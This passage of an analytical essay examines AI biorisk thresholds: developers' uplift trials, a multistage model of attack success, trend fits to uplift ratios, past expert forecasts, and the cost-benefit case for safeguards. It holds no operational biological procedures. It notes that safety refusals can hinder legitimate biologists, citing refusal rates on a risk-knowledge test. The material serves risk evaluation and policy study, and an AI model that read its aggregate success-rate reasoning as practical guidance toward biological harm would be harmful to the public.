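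The two thresholds also use different baselines. A control group with internet search but no AI reasonably approximates OpenAI's 2021 baseline. For Anthropic's CB-2, the control group would need the best language models of 2023, and none of the trials described so far gave its control group any of these. If the 2023 models helped at all, a new model would therefore show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's.

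Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It adds that on a literal reading of CB-2 as then worded, "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 the following month, in May 2026.

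That was at least the second change to the upper threshold. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the March 2025 version covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 the wording covered expert-backed teams, and it now covers models that can stand in for scarce specialists. Anthropic designed its virus protocol trials with the March 2025 version in mind, so anyone who extrapolated their results to the upper threshold would have used a definition that has since changed twice.

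OpenAI's thresholds may also change. The April 2025 framework was still in use in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). But Constantin (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming.

OpenAI's numerical marks for High are benchmark scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that it released to approved organisations on 30 October. The model answered 78.3% of questions correctly on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, where the indicative mark for High is 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might be hiding, which raised the score to 85.0%. After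 this adjustment, the model passed the marks on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High.

These scores come from the model working alone, so they aren't in the same units as an uplift ratio. They also indicate only that a model has reached the High threshold, and OpenAI has assumed since GPT-5 that its leading models have. Anterola and colleagues found no published test that would show that a model had crossed the Critical threshold, which models have not yet reached.

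Google DeepMind's definition comes closest to a numerical threshold, because expected harm can in principle be quantified. However, no trial measures it, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company still relies on its own internal judgement. To estimate expected harm from an uplift ratio, an analyst needs a model of everything that would have to happen between the uplift and the harm.

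### From one stage to the whole chain

Anterola and colleagues set out such a model. They define risk as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success would cause. An attempt has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is a product:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that someone completes a stage, given that they completed all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues use six stages. Some depend mainly on information, which language models supply easily, and others on physical resources or hands-on skill.

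The following example has four stages and invented numbers.

| Case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 40% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Model doubles success at stage 1 | 80% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Model doubles success at every stage | 80% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 16 in 10,000 |
| No model, but four routes through stages 2 and 4 | 40% | 18.5% | 10% | 18.5% | 14 in 10,000 |

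In the second row, the model doubles the chance of overall success, but 9,998 attempts in 10,000 still fail. Even a model that made stage 1 certain would raise the total to only 2.5 in 10,000. This part of the argument is reassuring, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* makes it in general terms by describing biological knowledge as only one part of a chain.

The third row is less reassuring, because modest help at every stage multiplies into a large effect. A trial of stage 1 alone would give an uplift ratio of 2 in both the second and third rows, although the chance of overall success is eight times higher in the third. Existing tests concentrate on the stages that depend on information, and Anterola and colleagues found no agreed way to test AI's effect on some of the later stages.

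The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included a short chain of three core tasks. Active Site explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of passing all three is the product of the chances for each. But multiplying the published pass rates gives too low a figure. For the group with models, 69% × 16% × 18% is 2.0%, but 5.2% finished. For the control group, the product is 1.2%, but 6.6% finished. People who passed one task were more likely than average to pass the next. Each p in the formula allows for this because it applies only to people who passed the earlier steps. An analyst who takes pass rates from separate trials with separate participants doesn't have these conditional rates and will probably underestimate the chance of completing the whole chain.

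Alternative routes also weaken the reassurance. If a stage can be completed in several ways, a person fails only if every one of them fails:

chance of completing the stage = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Here each r is the chance that one route works. Four routes with a 5% chance each give an 18.5% chance that at least one works. In the last row of the table, both of the hardest stages have four such routes, and the overall chance of success is 14 times higher than in the first row, without any help from a language model. A risk estimate based on a single route at these stages is therefore too low.

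But this formula assumes that the routes fail independently and that someone has the time and money to try them all. If the same missing skill blocks all four, the chance of success stays close to 5%. Anterola and colleagues say experts disagree about how far routes can substitute for one another, and that the answer may depend on who is trying.

They also expect the physical barriers to weaken as laboratory automation and specialised design software improve, so they treat the reassurance as a temporary assumption that needs monitoring. Factors that an analyst holds constant when estimating a trend may therefore start to change while trials of the earlier stages show nothing unusual.

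Past events can't settle these questions, because sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era are so rare that nobody has observed the success rate of a whole chain. The probabilities in the formula have to come from expert judgement, so Anterola and colleagues describe a shared threshold without setting one. It would be met when the uplift ratio for the whole chain exceeded a limit, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios and the gain came from the stages that currently hold people back. Using the 90th percentile means acting when as few as one scenario in ten exceeds the limit. The stage-by-stage estimates needed for the simulation do not yet exist.

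### A line through three ratios

Suppose that we set the threshold aside and ask only how fast uplift is growing. The best candidates for a trend are the ratios from Anthropic's virus protocol task: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), 1.82 for Opus 4 (May 2025) and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The simplest trend assumes that uplift grows by a constant percentage each month:

natural logarithm of the ratio = a + b × months since February 2025

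The best-fitting line has a slope, b, of 0.040 a month, which is a doubling time of about 17 months. The line accounts for 75% of the variation in the logarithms.

The uncertainty is enormous, however. Two points fix a line, so the third is the only information about how far results scatter around it. Statisticians call this one residual degree of freedom. The 95% interval for the slope is:

b ± t × SE = 0.040 ± 12.7 × 0.023

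SE is the standard error of the slope, and t is large (12.7) because there are only three points. The interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.34 a month, which covers everything from uplift halving in under three months to uplift doubling in about two. Even if there were no trend, three points would line up this well about one time in three.

If extended, the line reaches a ratio of 5 in September 2027. Anthropic used that ratio as the upper limit in its earlier acquisition trials. But the data don't set a latest date for reaching it, because the interval for the slope includes zero and negative values, and a flat or falling line would never reach 5.

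The line also does badly in the only available check, where its prediction is probably too high just three months after the last data point. For February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it predicts a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.09 to 59. Anthropic published no ratio for that model, but people using it scored 52% on the protocol task. Control groups in the three earlier trials averaged between 27% and 34%, and a control average in that range would give Opus 4.6 a ratio between 1.5 and 1.9.

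Small changes to the data change the slope considerably. The table shows the calculation repeated with the lower ratio that Opus 4.5 would have under Anthropic's revised score, with a rough estimate for Opus 4.6 added to the original three, and with the headline ratios, which mix two tasks, from the cards published at each model's release.

| Ratios in the fit | Slope per month | Doubling time | 95% interval for the slope |
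|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32, 1.82, 1.97 | 0.040 | 17 months | −0.26 to 0.34 |
| 1.32, 1.82, 1.80 (revised Opus 4.5, assuming the same control score) | 0.029 | 24 months | −0.31 to 0.37 |
| 1.32, 1.82, 1.97, 1.68 (adding Opus 4.6, assuming a control score of 31%) | 0.019 | 37 months | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| 2.1, 2.53, 1.97 (headline ratios at release) | −0.012 | None, since uplift falls | −0.34 to 0.31 |

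In the third row, adding one more trial halves the slope but makes the interval much narrower, because with two degrees of freedom the multiplier drops from 12.7 to 4.3. If results continued to scatter around the line as much as the first three did, eight trials three months apart would narrow the interval for a slope of 0.040 to between 0.021 and 0.059. The doubling time would then be between 12 and 33 months, which is precise enough to be useful.

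### What the simple fit leaves out

Each ratio has its own sampling error, but the calculation treats the ratios as exact and estimates the scatter only from the points' distances from the line. We again assume that each group had ten people and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If sampling error were the only source of scatter around the line, the interval for the slope would be −0.005 to 0.085.

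This is the reading of the data most favourable to the trend, since nearly all of that interval is above zero. It holds only if nothing else differed between the trials, but participants had twice as long with Opus 4.5 as with Opus 4.

The fit also assumes that the errors in the three ratios are independent, which is reasonable here because each model had its own control group. Adding points from trials in which several models shared a control group would make the trend look more certain than it is.

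Selective publication can also distort the trend. Anthropic decides which results to publish as ratios, and the published ratios stop just before the model whose users scored lower. There may be an innocent reason, such as the different time limits, but the missing ratio would probably have flattened the trend.

Ratios also have a ceiling. With a control average of 34%, the ratio can't exceed about 2.9. The fitted line passes that in August 2026 and predicts scores above 100% from then on. The trend therefore has to level off at some point, and the three points are consistent with it already doing so. Between February and May 2025 the ratio rose at a rate that would double it in about six months, but between May and November it rose at a rate that would take more than four years to double it.

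A curve that rises quickly and then levels off can pass through all three points exactly. If I assume that the monthly gain shrinks by a constant percentage, the curve levels off at a ratio of 1.98, just below the limit of 2 that Anthropic had registered for this task. The straight line crosses 2 a few weeks before the release of Opus 4.5. The curve has three adjustable parameters, so its exact fit to three points isn't evidence for it, but the data can't rule it out.

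The shape of a trend may remain uncertain even with far more data. METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task that models can complete, has become the best-known trend in AI capabilities, and METR's researchers describe its growth as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the same 15 leading models, released between 2019 and November 2025. This curve fits the data more closely than the exponential curve, and its growth starts to slow in June 2025.

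That comparison favours the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the longest and most recent horizons dominate, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits have different aims and that the data alone can't rule out either continued growth or a plateau.

A later estimate is well above the limit their S-curve implied. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the limit was less than five hours. METR has since estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, the warning about the choice of curve is fair. If 15 points spread over nearly seven years could fit two such different forecasts, three points from nine months could fit many more.

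### How earlier forecasts turned out

Expert forecasts might do better than a fitted line, because experts can draw on more than a handful of trials. But their forecasts have been poor so far, with errors in both directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters of the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. The median respondent expected AI to do so after 2030, according to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already reached that level by April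 2025.

The respondents' forecasts were off by at least five years on a question about a test that already existed. By their own conditional estimates, the relevant risk had risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But that figure depends on what they thought such a test score would imply about real-world ability, and laboratory evidence soon gave reason to doubt that inference.

According to METR, most domain experts and top forecasters expected the models to help novices in the Active Site trial more than they did, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat when they saw the results. Experts therefore overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, but greatly underestimated how quickly it would improve at a written virology test. Each of these is a single outcome, and the trial's estimate is imprecise, but together they suggest that the hard part of a biological forecast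 is inferring what people can do with a model from what it knows.

Ånestrand's *AI and Biological Risk* (2025) tries to put dates on the thresholds themselves. It gives median dates for four levels of help:

| Level of help | Median date |
|---|---|
| Experts working with known weapons | Already passed in 2025 |
| Novices working with known weapons (roughly CB-1 and High) | Late 2025 |
| Experts developing new weapons (roughly CB-2 and Critical) | Late 2026 |
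| Novices developing new weapons | Early 2028 |

Ånestrand had too little biological evidence to estimate the third of these dates, and used METR's trend for software tasks instead. The calculation starts from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, which was 2 hours 17 minutes for tasks the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach about nine hours by April 2026. The horizon for an 80% success rate is usually about a quarter as long, so it would take two more doublings, until December 2026, to reach eight hours. Ånestrand then reasons that a system that reliably completes a day's expert work could probably help experts with new weapons.

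Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark in February 2026, about two months ahead of this schedule. The biological part of the forecast has not been borne out as clearly. Anthropic judged in June that its newest models had not crossed CB-2, though with less confidence than before, and at the end of October OpenAI still rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High rather than Critical. Late 2026 isn't over, so the date could still be right, but predicting the software trend well is not evidence for the assumption that links it to biology. Ånestrand calls such measures very weak proxies for biological capability at best.

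The forecast date for novices is hard to score because the thresholds have no units. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August while saying it had no definitive evidence. Neither company said a model had been shown to cross. A forecaster who said "late 2025" can claim to have been about right or slightly late, and a critic can reply that the crossing has still not been demonstrated.

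### Acting without a date

Developers need not wait for better data before they add safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety, and for leaning towards safety while data are scarce. The argument is that failing to restrict a dangerous model could lead to an epidemic, while restricting one that turns out to be harmless loses the developer some revenue and deprives some scientists of a useful tool.

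Safeguards that cost C and have a probability p of preventing a loss of L are worth having if p × L is greater than C. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost, a probability above 0.1% is enough. Uncertainty about the trend is no reason to delay in that case, because a slope that could be anything from steeply negative to steeply positive can't bring the probability of danger down that far.

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task. The estimate fell to 0.4% if models also had stronger protection against misuse and the law required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. The experts were judging a hypothetical world,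 their other forecasts were wrong, and developers' own safeguards would account for only part of the reduction. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the reduction would justify considerable expense.

The time it takes to build safeguards strengthens the argument. METR points out that recent ones probably took teams of engineers months, so a company that starts only when a trial finds danger will be late. A company can build safeguards before deciding whether to switch them on, and weak evidence can be enough to justify building them. METR concedes that its plan for trials every six months fails if the next trial is too far off or if the developer can't reverse a release, as when it publishes a model for anyone to download.

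The weakness of this reasoning is that a large enough L justifies almost any restriction, including ones that do little good. So p has to be the chance that a particular safeguard prevents the harm, and C has to include the research it obstructs. Safeguards do hinder legitimate research. Infobae reports that on the test of risk-related knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same underlying model, refused 9.4%. OpenAI offers the more permissive version only to organisations it has vetted, which hinders legitimate biologists less without opening that version to everyone.

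The argument from unequal losses also barely depends on a trend. It would be almost as strong if Anthropic had published one ratio instead of three, or if the fitted line were flat, because it rests on the size of the possible loss and the inability of current trials to exclude it. The argument does not support a predicted date for crossing the threshold. To predict one, an analyst would need a threshold in the units of the trials, a slope that is clearly different from zero, and some reason to prefer one curve over another.

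A projected date can even make a developer less cautious. A developer that expected models to reach the danger threshold in September 2027 might put off safeguards until the summer before, although its next trial would probably have changed the trend line behind that date.
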